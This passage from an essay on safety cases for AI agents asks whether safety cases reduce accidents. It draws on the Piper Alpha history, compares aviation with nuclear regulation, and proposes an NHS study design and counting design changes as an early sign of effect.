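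The Government of Canada warns that employees who hand their decisions to agents can gradually get out of practice and become slower to notice that something is wrong. It suggests having experts occasionally do the agent's task by hand and compare the results. Staff could test safety cases in the same way, by rebuilding one branch of the argument from the raw evidence once a year and seeing whether they reach the same conclusion.

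### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody has shown this convincingly, as Buhl and colleagues concede, and the history of the method shows why better evidence is hard to get.

In 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case, and Britain made this law in 1992. The industry accepted all 106 of the inquiry's recommendations, which included better control of maintenance work, so nobody could say how much of any later drop in accidents came from safety cases.

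Differences in accident rates between industries are also weak evidence of whether safety cases work, because each industry has its own technology, accident investigators and inspectors. Leveson points out that commercial aviation achieved a very good safety record mainly through detailed certification rules. Britain has long used safety cases for nuclear power, while American regulators have relied more on prescriptive rules.

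A better study would compare similar organisations that start writing safety cases at different times. The NHS might allow this, because hospitals install the same software on different dates and prepare their local cases with different degrees of care. Assessors who don't know the hospitals' incident records could grade the cases, and researchers could then count the patient-safety incidents involving the software. Good hospitals might write better cases and also be safer for other reasons, so the researchers would have to compare each hospital's record before and after it wrote its safety case. They would also need to adjust for differences in reporting, since a hospital that takes safety cases seriously may record more incidents even if fewer occur.

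For agents, companies could measure an effect much sooner by counting the design changes that result from writing the case. If the grocer discovers that its bank file goes out 15 hours before the hold ends and corrects the schedule, the case has prevented a specific failure. Such changes don't prove that accidents fall overall, but a company can observe them within weeks. If a case leads to no changes, managers have reason to ask what writing it achieved.
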